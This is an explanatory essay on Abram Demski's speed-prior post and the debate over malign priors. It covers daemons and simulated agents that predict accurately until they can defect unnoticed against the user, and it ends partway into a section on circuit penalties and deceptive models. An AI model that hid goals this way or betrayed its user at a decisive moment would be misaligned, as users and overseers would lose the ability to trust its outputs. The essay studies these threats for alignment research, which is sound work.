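# Abram Demski's "Exorcizing the Speed Prior?": does penalizing computation time remove malign inner optimizers?

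## Program priors, malign predictions and the penalty on running time

Abram Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) is a short, speculative post on the AI Alignment Forum about a risk in searching a huge space of computer programs for the one that predicts best. That program might be an agent with goals of its own, which predicts well only as long as doing so serves those goals. Alignment researchers at the time called such a program a daemon. Demski asked whether daemons would still get too much weight if one penalized programs for running time as well as length. He argued that a daemon would then be at most as probable as a program that simply contains the answer. He also called the argument "very fake", because it relies on an assumption about intelligence and search that he suspected a complexity theorist could refute.

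### How a prior over programs predicts

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of weights one gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. In a prior over programs, each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one eliminates every program whose output contradicts the bits so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with that of those that print 0. The remaining programs keep the same weights relative to one another, so a program's share of the total grows only when other programs are eliminated.

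Everything then depends on the starting weights. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, from the 1960s, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and ignores everything else about it. The result is the universal prior, usually written M. In the notation of Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the probability of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

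where |p| is the length of p in bits. Equivalently, M(x) is the chance that a universal computer prints something beginning with x if fair coin flips supply its program. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs of any importance agree with them. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 0 next. Program B is 14 bits long and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so 0 gets a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the next bit is 1, A is ruled out and B alone determines the prediction after that, however small its initial weight.

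M is attractive because its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities if any computable process generates the data. Their total expected error is also finite, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explains in *The New AI* (2003). However, no computer can calculate M. Its definition does not include running time, so a program that runs for a trillion years before printing a bit has the same weight as a program of the same length that prints it at once.

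### Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that anyone who used the universal prior to make important decisions would give strangers some control over those decisions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with examples and rough numbers.

A program could predict what a certain person will type next by simulating the person and the room. Another could simulate our whole universe from the beginning and read off the typing. The universe program may well be shorter, because the early universe takes fewer bits to specify than a room with a human in it. But it also needs an address to pick out this keyboard from everything else in the universe, and that address is long. Both of these straightforward programs are therefore fairly long, so a stranger program could be shorter.

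The odder program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, which programmers have written in as little as 6 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an output rule, such as "report this cell every so many ticks". The total is roughly 16 bytes, and he takes 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The 8-byte figure is a guess. Eight bytes can describe an eight-by-eight block of cells, but Xu does not exhibit a block that leads to anything alive. Even a large error here would leave the argument intact, because Xu reckons that the data fed in before an important decision would carry at least a million bytes of information, so any program still under consideration has to account for far more than 1,000 bytes.

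Suppose agents evolve in the simple universe and come to control much of it. Once they discover how simple their physics is, they can infer that a short program computes their world, and that this program has significant weight for anyone who predicts with the universal prior. Whatever they do at the location the output rule reads then becomes a prediction in someone else's universe. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to use this. They identify the simplest output rules, simulate places where someone relies on the prior for a high-stakes decision, and write out the bits that person is about to observe. Their program gains influence because its output matches the data, and they can write different bits when they choose. A prior is malign if agents inside its high-weight programs can steer it in this way.

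Each step sounds extravagant, but the currency is bits, and bits are cheap. If only one civilization in a thousand would bother with such a scheme, that costs about 10 of them. The agents also save some. They can ignore every universe where nobody uses a version of the prior that favors their own world, and Xu puts the remaining fraction at between one in a million and one in a billion. They can ignore unimportant decisions too, which he puts at 999 in 1,000. Together that is worth some 30 to 40 bits, which a program that starts from plain physics would have to spend on its address. (Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update.)

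A natural objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later makes malign predictions must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program doesn't specify this change. It contains some physics and an output rule, and the agents come up with the plan themselves.

The universal prior admits such programs because it does not reduce a program's weight for long running time. To produce one bit, the program has to simulate a universe until life appears, continue until a civilization has mastered physics, and then run that civilization's simulations of other worlds. Christiano (2018), in *Open Question*, attributed the problem with Solomonoff's method to "too much compute".

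### The dispute over the argument

LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from June 2018 to April 2025. The disagreement in them is mostly about what the simulated agents could know.

Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants of a simulated world get no evidence about which of its features are output as predictions. The machine simulates the world on its work tapes and writes predictions to a separate write-only tape, and nothing that happens on the output tape affects the work tapes. For every machine that writes 1 in a given state, an equally probable machine writes 0 in the same state. Inhabitants who built a beacon at some special-looking place would therefore only be guessing that it affected the output. They can infer at most that their world's output has matched someone's data so far, which is a reason to carry on as normal.

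Christiano answered that honest programs have the same difficulty. No bare set of machine instructions reports the pixels of a camera on Earth, so a program needs a lot of extra machinery to find the camera. He therefore compared the share of possible output rules that pick out that camera with the share that pick out something a very old and capable civilization can control, such as the most energetic events in its universe. He thought the second share was far larger, since the civilization can write on many channels at once and never needs to learn which one is being read. His argument seems the stronger one, because a malign program only has to beat its rivals. Cohen was not persuaded. In his view, the story keeps replacing sensible goal-directed behavior with wild guesses, a few bits at a time, until the agents' intelligence contributes very little.

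In August 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that because the universal prior is uncomputable, agents inside a program cannot compute it or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people using some computable stand-in, and a stand-in fit for practical use would favor fast programs and give little weight to one that must first simulate galaxies. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior but cannot reason about it in detail, whereas they can reason about practical priors in detail but cannot influence them. One commenter replied that manipulation takes less knowledge than this, since an expert advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. That is a fair point, but the replies did not work out how good the agents' approximation would have to be.

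Cole Wyeth had been a skeptic for another reason. He thought reasoning with the universal prior was correct, so if the prior gives weight to being in a simulation, we should too, and no attack has taken place. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) withdraws part of this. Solomonoff's method does not assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could equally come from the inside of a star. A plain-physics hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to single out an inhabited planet with a sensor on it, while a hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision makers already implies most of that information.

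Wyeth still saw many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early (Demski had pointed out that very late times may take many bits to specify), and contain a lot of computing power and inhabitants who want to use it to influence other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight each time a decisive moment passes without interference. In April 2025 he guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, though he no longer thought the argument obviously flawed.

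### The speed prior

If programs that simulate universes gain influence because the prior ignores running time, an obvious remedy is to penalize running time. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed such a prior in *The Speed Prior*, for reasons unrelated to safety. He wanted predictions that a computer could calculate. He assumed that a machine with limited resources generates the data we observe, and postulated that the total prior probability of all strings that take longer than time t to compute should be at most inversely proportional to t.

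His construction runs all programs side by side on a schedule. In phase i, every program of length L up to i gets 2^(i-L) steps, so a program gets half as many steps for each extra bit of length and twice as many in each new phase. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps therefore first finishes in phase 20. Phase i has weight 2^(-i), and within a phase each program that has printed the string adds 2^(-L).

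Program length counts twice in this recipe, once in the number of steps a program is allowed and again in the program's own weight. Filan and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length L and running time t the weight 2^(-2L)/t. They proposed a variant with the weight 2^(-L)/t. Demski's post omits the phases and uses this simpler form, in which doubling the running time halves a program's weight, as does adding one bit to its length.

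| Prior | Weight of a program | One more bit | Twice the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(-L) | halves the weight | no effect |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2^(-2L)/t | quarters the weight | halves the weight |
| Variant of Filan and colleagues, and Demski's form | 2^(-L)/t | halves the weight | halves the weight |

The choice between the two speed priors matters for Demski's argument, which works only if one extra bit of program length is penalized as much as one doubling of running time.

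His form of the speed prior adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length and gives the program a weight of 2 to the minus that total. If program A from the earlier example takes 1,024 steps and program B takes 16, A's total is 10 + 10 = 20 and B's is 14 + 4 = 18. B then has four times A's weight, so the probability of a 1 rises from about 6% to 80%.

The variant predicts well. Filan and colleagues showed that it makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. It is also computable, but their algorithm takes doubly exponential time in general, which is too slow for practical use.

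The logarithm makes the penalty a weak defense against simulated universes. Multiplying a program's running time by 2^100, a number with 31 digits, adds only 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, to its penalty. That is less than Xu's allowance for the Game of Life universe itself. Multiplying the running time by 2^1,000 adds 125 bytes, while the data run to a million bytes. Christiano and others argued in 2019 about whether simulated agents could overcome such a penalty.

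### Daemons

Demski's post is about a more compact threat, the daemon. Christiano describes a daemon as a consequentialist, an agent that picks its actions for their results, and says it happens to be motivated to predict well, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may use its "predictions" to get what it wants at the user's expense. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* gives "optimization daemon" and "inner optimizer" as earlier names for what researchers now call a mesa-optimizer. Its standard example is humanity, because natural selection optimized for reproduction and produced creatures with aims of their own.

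The human case differs a little from the one Christiano had in mind, as came out in the comments on his post. People like tasty food because eating it used to lead to reproductive success. Christiano called this kind of agent an upstream daemon, since it pursues something that leads to good performance on the training data. The daemons in the speed-prior argument are downstream daemons, which perform well as a means to something else, such as their own survival. He thought downstream daemons less likely but much harder to deal with, because they watch for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

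A daemon and a simulated civilization both predict accurately in order to gain influence, and neither can be identified from its record before its first malign prediction. A daemon is itself the program that the search selects, whereas the program selected in the civilization's case contains only physics and an output rule. The civilization's agents arise as a by-product of running that program, and they must first figure out that anyone is using its output. A daemon doesn't have to simulate galaxies or guess at an output channel. It needs running time only for its own thinking, so it is harder than a civilization to eliminate by penalizing running time.

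## Demski's argument step by step

Demski published *Exorcizing the speed prior* on July 22, 2018. It builds on an intuition similar to one in Christiano's *Open question*, that a daemon is a wasteful way to solve a problem because a more efficient program could skip the reasoning about why to solve it. Christiano suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would rule out daemons. Demski thought this would be harder to argue for the speed prior. He hoped that his "very fake" argument might inspire real mathematics later.

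He started from a pessimistic thought. People search a rich space of programs when they don't know how to write the solution themselves, and a rich enough space contains agents. If intelligence is fundamentally search, then anyone who wants an intelligent system has to run a search of this kind, and trying to get one without daemons looks hopeless. Demski assumed that intelligence really is like this and tried to show that the assumption is good news. (He set aside a milder possibility, that intelligence is search but the spaces it searches need not contain daemons.)

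### The premises

The post is informal prose, but its argument has four premises:

1. Daemons arise when we search a rich space of programs for a solution that we cannot write down.
2. An agent can be intelligent only through brute-force search, which means trying candidates one after another, or through built-in knowledge that narrows the search. The usual name for such knowledge is advice bits.
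3. Each advice bit halves the search.
4. Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time costs as much as adding one bit to its length.

The first premise explains where daemons come from, but the arithmetic doesn't use it. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes this process as crystallization, in which heavy optimization pressure on a system turns it into an optimizer. The fourth premise is the definition of Demski's speed prior.

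The other two premises are the contentious ones. Demski supports them by observing that a modest number of bits can locate something in an exponentially large space. For example, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one object among about a million. But this shows only that 20 bits of knowledge *can* cut a search by a factor of a million. The argument also requires that 20 bits can never cut it by more, and the observation doesn't support that.

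### The derivation

Suppose a task has one right answer, n bits long. A direct solution stores the answer and costs about n bits. A searching agent might instead contain k advice bits, which leave n - k bits unknown, so it tries up to 2^(n-k) candidates. The agent also needs a search loop, a test for recognizing the right answer, and goals. If s is the length of all that extra code, then the agent's speed-prior cost is

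length + log2(running time) = (k + s) + (n - k) = n + s.

The k cancels because whatever an agent saves in length by leaving out part of the answer, it loses in running time by searching for that part. Demski writes that "there's no reason to search rather than just have the answer". Since s cannot be negative, the agent's combined penalty for length and time is never below n, and its weight is at most that of the direct solution.

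This leaves out a few small corrections. The direct solution needs a few instructions to print what it stores. Each trial takes more than one step, which slows the searcher, but it finishes sooner if the right answer happens to come early in the order of trials. If someone chose the order to put the right answer early, that order is a form of advice, which the program has to contain.

In this argument, only the person running the outer search over programs has to be intelligent. The search selects for good performance, and the programs it covers include whatever an intelligent agent would eventually find.

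### A 100-bit example

Suppose the task is to open a locked file with a 100-bit passcode, and a program can check a code by trying it. One program stores the passcode. Another has no information about it and tries all 2^100 codes. A third has 40 bits of advice and tries the remaining 2^60 codes. If we count only the bits of advice and the base-2 logarithm of search time, the totals are 100 + 0, 0 + 100 and 40 + 60, so the three programs tie at 100 bits.

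The searchers' extra code then counts against them. Suppose it takes 30 bits. Both this figure and the 100 bits for the task are unrealistically small, since an agent with goals would need far more code and a task that called for such an agent would also need far more bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Search steps | Cost under the universal prior | Cost under Demski's speed prior | Cost under Schmidhuber's speed prior |
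|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 100 | none | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Search with 40 advice bits | 70 | 2^60 | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Brute-force search | 30 | 2^100 | 30 | 130 | 160 |

Under the universal prior, the brute-force searcher has 2^70 times the weight of the direct solution. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to try every code, but the universal prior ignores running time. Under Demski's speed prior, the direct solution has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of either searcher.

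The last column shows why the phrase "the speed prior" needs caution. Schmidhuber's original version counts length twice, so leaving out one bit of the answer reduces the length penalty by two bits and increases the running-time penalty by only one. The brute-force searcher's total penalty is then 40 bits lower than the direct solution's. If the answer is long enough, penalizing length even slightly more than Demski does would favor the searchers.

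### What the bound leaves open

Demski concedes that "at most equally likely" may be a rather sad conclusion. If the searcher's extra code were very short, a daemon would have almost as much weight as the direct solution. The gap also doesn't widen as tasks get harder. If the answer were a million bits long instead of 100, the daemon would still be only 30 bits behind, provided its code stayed the same length. More data doesn't help either while the daemon predicts correctly, because both programs keep their relative weights.

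The bound also applies to only one program at a time, a limitation the post does not discuss. This is good enough if the user selects the single program with the highest weight, but predictions made with the whole prior depend on the total weight of all the daemons, and there may be a great many of them. Suppose that 20 of the 30 extra bits describe the agent's goals, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to perform well for now. There are then about a million such daemons, which offsets the 20 bits. There are also 100 ways to divide the work between advice and search, from no advice bits to 99, which offsets another 6 or 7 bits. The combined weight of the daemons is then roughly a tenth of the direct solution's, instead of a billionth.

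This calculation is crude because direct solutions have variants too, and many searching programs would have no harmful goals. But it shows that a bound on each program gives little information about the total without a count of the programs.

I think the more serious gap is between a single answer and a policy, a rule for responding to many different inputs.

Suppose there are a thousand locked files, each with its own passcode. A program that stores every passcode needs 100,000 bits. The brute-force searcher can use the same 30 bits of code for every file. It runs a thousand times longer than it would for one file, but this adds only 10 bits, so its total penalty is about 140 bits. That is now far lower than the penalty for the program that stores the passcodes.

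Because the files are separate, a program can search for the thousand codes one at a time, so the search times add instead of multiplying. Demski's formula would still hold if the program had to search for all the codes at once, as a single string of 100,000 bits. Specifying that the problem splits into parts takes very few bits, and each of those bits cuts the running time by far more than half on average. Search therefore has the advantage over a direct solution whenever a program can reuse it, unless the answers have enough in common for the direct solution to compress them.

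### Demski's doubts and the human genome

One of Demski's own doubts supports the same conclusion. He writes that many problems seem to require intelligence, and that a large neural network trained in a complex enough setting might learn to be a general consequentialist reasoner because no big compressed policy would do as well.

He also acknowledges that many fast algorithms can optimize in interesting cases and may look somewhat like agents. He has to assume that none of them is intelligent in a worrying sense. Humans seem to be a counterexample, since we design bridges and write books without trying every possibility. Demski attributes this to the genetic code, which he says gives us many compressed advice bits, so we benefit from computation evolution has already done.

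A commenter on *Exorcizing the speed prior* checked this explanation by comparing the human genome with 20 gigabytes of human writing. The genome contains about 4 billion bits, most of which describe low-level biology, and it is unclear how evolution could have obtained advice about spacecraft design. If every other letter of a book is random, no choice of the remaining letters will make it a good book, so the commenter reckoned that people must have optimized more than half of the text, which is over 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits. Search time can't make up the difference, because the commenter put humanity's total running time at 10^36 steps, counting every neuron firing, and the base-2 logarithm of that is only about 120.

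On Demski's premises, humanity could supply at most 4 billion plus 120 bits of optimization, a twentieth of what its books seem to contain. The genome figure is a little low. Duke University's *Genome Revolution* course slides give 3.2 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 6.4 billion bits, which still leaves more than 70 billion bits unexplained.

The reply was that evolution's advice could be a short program, such as a learning algorithm similar to a neural network. A short program can produce a lot of apparent optimization. For example, a species might write 20-gigabyte books containing only the letter "a". Random typing would almost never produce such a book, but a few bits can specify it.

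The reply is right that an improbable output can have a short description, so a genome can be much shorter than the books people write. But this undermines Demski's conclusion. If a program of a few billion bits can learn to write 80 billion bits' worth of books, then that intelligent program has far more weight under the speed prior than one that directly stores the books. The original estimate also leaves out the information people take in through their senses. Some of what is in the books came from the world, so neither the genome nor any search had to supply it.

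### The worst case, reversed

Demski suggests that even a reader who rejects the premises might accept that they lead to the conclusion. If so, the risk from daemons is worst when some kinds of intelligence don't look like search and we don't know what all of them are. The risk is lower if all intelligence is search, because a daemon then has no advantage over the answer it would find. In the worst case, a daemon could be smarter, in a significant sense, than the search that found it, and the search would tend to select such agents because they solve problems more efficiently. Arbital likewise uses "daemon" especially for an optimizer more powerful than the system that produced it.

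In the passcode example, suppose some unknown method finds the code in 2^20 steps, and a daemon that uses it takes 50 bits to write, including 20 bits for its goals. Program length plus the base-2 log of running time is then 70 bits for the daemon and 100 for the direct solution, so the daemon gets about a billion times the weight.

Demski does not mention that a program using the same method without the goals would need only 50 bits. That program is in the space of programs whether or not anyone has discovered the method, so on efficiency alone it ranks above the agent. Daemons would dominate only if the method were hard to separate from an agent with goals, or if there were enough daemons to outweigh the method's advantage. Demski left open which of these worlds we live in. One commenter thought the supposed worst case, in which there are unknown kinds of intelligence, was the most likely.

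## Searches that cost less than the bits they save

Demski's argument requires each bit of advice to halve a search and never shorten it by more than that. A commenter on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* offered a counterexample from school algebra.

In a system of linear equations over the two-element field F2, every unknown is 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Each equation specifies whether the number of 1s among certain unknowns is even or odd. With 1,000 unknowns, brute force tries up to 2^1000 candidates. Gaussian elimination picks an equation that contains the first unknown and adds it to every other equation containing that unknown, which cancels the unknown there. It repeats this for each remaining unknown. Each of the 1,000 rounds changes at most 1,000 equations of about 1,000 terms, so solving the system takes about a billion steps, or 2^30.

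The logarithm of that running time is 30, while a program that stores the answer needs 1,000 bits. Elimination therefore has a higher probability under the speed prior if its code is shorter than 970 bits. The code's length depends on the programming language but not on the size of the problem. With 10,000 unknowns, elimination takes about 2^40 steps and the stored answer is 10,000 bits long. If the code takes 500 bits, each bit of code halves the search about twice in the smaller problem and about 20 times in the larger one.

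This only works if the elimination program needs no extra bits to store the equations. A random system of 1,000 equations takes about a million bits to write down, far more than its answer. If the equations arrive as input, or belong to data that every candidate program must print anyway, they don't affect the comparison.

Gaussian elimination also has no goals, and Demski had assumed that no fast algorithm of this kind is intelligent in a worrying sense. The example refutes the trade-off as a general rule about search, but he could still hold that it is true of intelligence. Another commenter rejected that narrower claim too, arguing that AI systems already used Bayesian inference, gradient descent and logic, and that methods such as mathematical reasoning work in many domains without being entirely search. Someone replied that AI does stochastic search, which is still search. But being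 a search is not enough for Demski's arithmetic, which requires that each failed trial rule out only one candidate.

If a lock only opens or stays shut, a program may have to try all 2^100 possible codes to find a 100-bit passcode, which adds 100 bits to its penalty for computation time. But if the lock displays how many bits are right, the program can start with all zeros, flip one bit at a time and keep every flip that raises the count. It then finds the code in about 100 trials, which adds about 7 bits. Gradient descent uses similar feedback on partial progress. It computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once.

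### Restricting the premise to NP-hard problems

The commenter who brought up linear equations also suggested a repair, assuming that the search problem is NP-hard. NP contains the problems whose proposed answers can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies every clause.

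The commenter doubted that this was a good model of intelligence. If it were, any intelligent agent would have an enormous description, and there would be no better way to construct one than brute force.

NP-hardness is too weak an assumption for Demski's argument, which needs a search for n unknown bits to take about 2^n steps. Researchers had solved 3-SAT in about 1.31^n steps years before his post. For 1,000 variables that is about 2^390 steps, so the speed prior penalizes a fixed search program by about 390 bits plus the length of its code, while storing the answer takes 1,000 bits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is also too weak. It states that 3-SAT requires 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero, but c could be small. The strong version, SETH, is much closer to Demski's premise. It allows longer clauses and states that,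 as the permitted clause length grows, the running time of the best possible algorithm gets arbitrarily close to 2^n.

Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted them in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For any fixed clause length, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in time

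2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), times a polynomial in the size of the formula.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm and a formalization in the proof checker Lean. The exponent in 2^o(n) grows more slowly than n. One program of fixed length handles formulas of every size, so for large enough n the program is far shorter than n bits.

However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the threshold for a related problem, Max-3-SAT, from 2^68364 clauses to about 2^1016, which is still beyond any physical computer. The older algorithms are therefore the relevant counterexample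 for a formula that someone could write down.

The saving also grows slowly. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the exponent for a formula with 2^100 variables would still be about two-thirds of n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms are consistent with a 1990 conjecture, which rules out an exponent as low as n^0.99 or n to any other fixed power below 1. If that conjecture is true, 3-SAT still takes nearly exponential time, but that bound is too weak for Demski's equality.

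Anthropic's discovery is also evidence against the NP-hard picture of intelligence. An internal research model found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Developers train such models by gradient descent, which is evidently a better way to build a capable reasoner than trying programs one by one.

### When checking a candidate is slow

The new algorithms speed up the search in 3-SAT, but they may not speed up the search for a program that predicts well. Checking an assignment in 3-SAT is quick, while checking a candidate program takes much longer because it has to run before anyone can judge it.

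To use them, one must first translate the test into a formula. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the standard conversion, which turns a computation of T steps into a circuit with on the order of T log T gates. Wu and Wang's *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) then turns a circuit with n inputs and g gates into 3-SAT formulas with n + g variables, or up to n + 3g if the gates have many inputs. The exponent in the running time therefore grows with the number of steps in the test as well as the number of unknown bits.

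Suppose there are 1,000 unknown bits and the check takes a million two-input gates. Brute force evaluates about a million gates for each of 2^1000 candidates, or about 2^1020 operations. The formula has 1,001,000 variables, so the 3-SAT algorithm matches brute force only if its exponent is about a thousandth of the number of variables. If checking n unknown bits takes n^2 gates, the known bound for the 3-SAT algorithm is worse than brute force for all large n. Fortnow's post reports the same dependence for machines that guess some bits and then check them, since the exponent in the new simulation grows with total running time, not with the number of guesses.

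Sometimes a much smaller overhead cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solution must be a connected set of nodes. The natural way to express connectedness uses on the order of n log n variables for n nodes, which is too many for the new bounds to remain subexponential in n.

A restricted version of Demski's premise could therefore still be true. Perhaps no fixed program can search n-bit candidates much faster than 2^n when the test is an arbitrary slow computation. Brunner and colleagues list a hypothesis of this type, for formulas with clauses of unlimited length, as still open. But that hypothesis concerns the hardest possible tests. Applying it to daemons would also require showing that tasks calling for intelligence have tests this opaque, whereas most things people are good at give some partial credit.

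### Finding cheap programs with stored tables

One search problem is to find the program that prints a given string with the lowest sum of length and log running time, the quantity the speed prior penalizes. The minimum sum is called the string's Kt complexity, a measure due to Leonid Levin. Brute force tries every program up to the required length.

Researchers have conjectured since the 1950s that any algorithm for finding the smallest circuit with a given truth table must search through all possible circuits. In *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems* (2023), Hirahara, Ilango and Williams refuted this for algorithms that take the form of large circuits. If the shortest description of a string is ℓ bits long, their circuits find a description of that length with about 2^(4ℓ/5) gates, times a polynomial in the time needed to decompress it. A 1,000-bit description takes about 2^800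 gates instead of 2^1000 trials. This works for every string when there is a fixed limit on running time, and for Kt complexity it works for most strings drawn from any efficiently computable distribution.

The circuits rely on stored tables. A decompressor is a function from short descriptions to long strings, so finding a description means inverting that function. In the 1990s, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor showed how to invert any function on n bits with a table of about 2^(3n/4) bits and about 2^(3n/4) steps per query. A circuit can't look up a table entry directly, so Hirahara and colleagues sort large batches of queries together, which raises the exponent from 3/4 to 4/5. They also hash the long string down to about the length of its description, so that the exponent depends only on the description's length.

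None of this helps a daemon under the speed prior, because the program would have to contain the circuit. The tables are part of the circuit, and each input size needs its own circuit. A program that contained 2^800 gates would be more than 2^800 bits long, while one that stores the answer needs only 1,000 bits. A short program could build the tables before using them, but that would require working through roughly all the candidates, which would eliminate the time saving.

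### Christiano's calculation

In 2021 Christiano asked what happens if a prior penalizes running time less than the speed prior does. He imagined looking for a program with some property that is simple to state and fairly quick to check, where the program itself is much more complicated than the property. If the penalty is small enough, the program with the highest weight will be one that searches for a program with the property and then runs it.

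Demski's example is a prior that penalizes a program by one bit each time its running time quadruples. Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2^2000 steps. Its running time adds 1,000 bits, for a total of 2,000. A brute-force search might have to run 2^1000 candidates for 2^2000 steps each, which takes 2^3000 steps and adds 1,500 bits. The search needs hardly any code because the property it looks for is so simple, so its total is little more than 1,500 bits.

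| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Cost if 4x the time is one bit | Cost if 2x the time is one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended program, stored | 1,000 | 2^2000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Brute-force search for it | near 0 | 2^3000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The two programs tie under Demski's speed prior, shown in the last column. Christiano concluded that the speed prior penalizes time as little as a prior reasonably can. If a prior penalizes time less, its top program will be a search that penalizes time more. Schmidhuber's original speed prior counts length twice, so it ranks programs exactly as Christiano's four-times prior does.

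A search faster than brute force breaks the tie between searching for a program and storing it. In Christiano's example, which leaves out the finished program's running time, a local search that improves a candidate by small changes can fill in a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps. The speed prior's penalty for this search is 500 bits, half the penalty for storing the program. Because the search halves the penalty for programs of any length, doubling the finished program's running time now counts as much as adding two bits to its length.

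If someone discovers a better search, program length matters even less. Christiano wrote that the limit is set "by whatever search algorithms work best". He suspected that it makes no sense to talk about the simplest program, or about any prior that gives less weight to speed than the best search does. A prior can specify any exchange rate between length and time, but the programs that score highest will trade one for the other at the rate of the best available search.

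This counts against Demski's conclusion. The search in the example is not a daemon, though, because it looks for the property the user asked for. Christiano mentions that it could go wrong if the property only approximates what the user wants, since a search inside the program may then exploit the difference.

He also thought the user could probably make the inner search part of the user's own search, which could learn that a certain local search works well and then use it to find the intended program directly. A commenter suggested a simpler remedy, in which the user runs the inner search and keeps the program it finds. This should be feasible because any inner search must be fast enough to run its own candidates. Both remedies require the user to recognize that the top program is a search and to separate the search from whatever else the program does.

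### A program that does science

In 2019 Christiano, Michael Cohen and Wei Dai argued over a case in which that separation may be difficult, while discussing whether agents inside a program could predict our world better than everything else in the speed prior. Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about decision theory and AI, asked why such agents would favor short prediction algorithms when they could use their intelligence to look for the best one regardless of length. Cohen answered that anyone choosing from an infinite list has to favor the early entries, and that changing the order only amounts to choosing a different universal computer.

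Christiano thought the order mattered a great deal. Suppose the exact laws of physics take n bits to write down but are very slow to simulate. A fast approximation, full of special cases and shortcuts, takes N bits to describe directly, where N is much larger than n. A program that "does science" can instead start from the n bits of physics and work out the approximation by reasoning.

In an invented example, the laws take 1,000 bits, the reasoning program 9,000 and the approximation 100,000. If the reasoning takes 2^100 steps, which adds 100 bits, the scientific program's total penalty is 10,100 bits, about a tenth of the approximation's length. Like Gaussian elimination, the scientific program derives a long answer from a short program in far fewer steps than brute force would need.

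Cohen called the comparison unfair. In his view, good reasoning is Bayesian updating, so an order based on reasoning is just the speed prior after it has seen some data. Christiano replied that the scientist isn't only updating on data. A scientist who knows the laws can judge an approximation by reasoning about how closely it follows them, before testing any of its predictions.

Cohen had a second, independent objection. The speed prior also contains programs that do science honestly. A program that does science and later turns on its user must be longer than one that only does science, so it gets less weight. Christiano answered that a program able to reason in general already contains almost everything it needs to turn on its user. (Xu makes the same point about the universal prior.) The extra length might therefore be very small, and the number of possible goals could offset it.

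Cohen thought this answer only worked if "reasoning" meant simulating an agent. He proposed a program that contains the exact laws and an instruction to find the best approximation that runs much faster. Christiano pointed out that a brute-force version would be so slow that it would get almost no weight, so the program needs a good search procedure, and he said any reasonable goal-directed agent would serve as one. He asked whether Cohen had an alternative that would beat every such agent on either length or speed.

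Cohen offered no specific algorithm, but he expected one to exist because the powerful algorithms that have been useful to humanity tend to have short descriptions. Linear algebra supports his view, since Gaussian elimination is surely shorter than an agent clever enough to invent it. But nobody has written a comparable procedure for finding fast approximations to physics, so the exchange ended without a program that either side could measure.

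Christiano saw good arguments against reasoning programs only in the limit where one ignores program length and penalizes only running time, because one can then rule out all reasoning. How steep the penalty has to be depends on how much computation the physics requires. He thought a penalty on circuit size might be steep enough, and considered it an interesting open question whether it would avoid every problem of this kind.

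## Stronger time penalties: minimal circuits and deceptive models

Counting logic gates penalizes computation far more steeply than the speed prior does. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. It has no loops, so a computation that repeats a step 2^100 times needs new gates for each repetition. Those steps add 100 bits to a program's penalty under the speed prior, but they take roughly 2^100 gates, or about 10^30, in a circuit.

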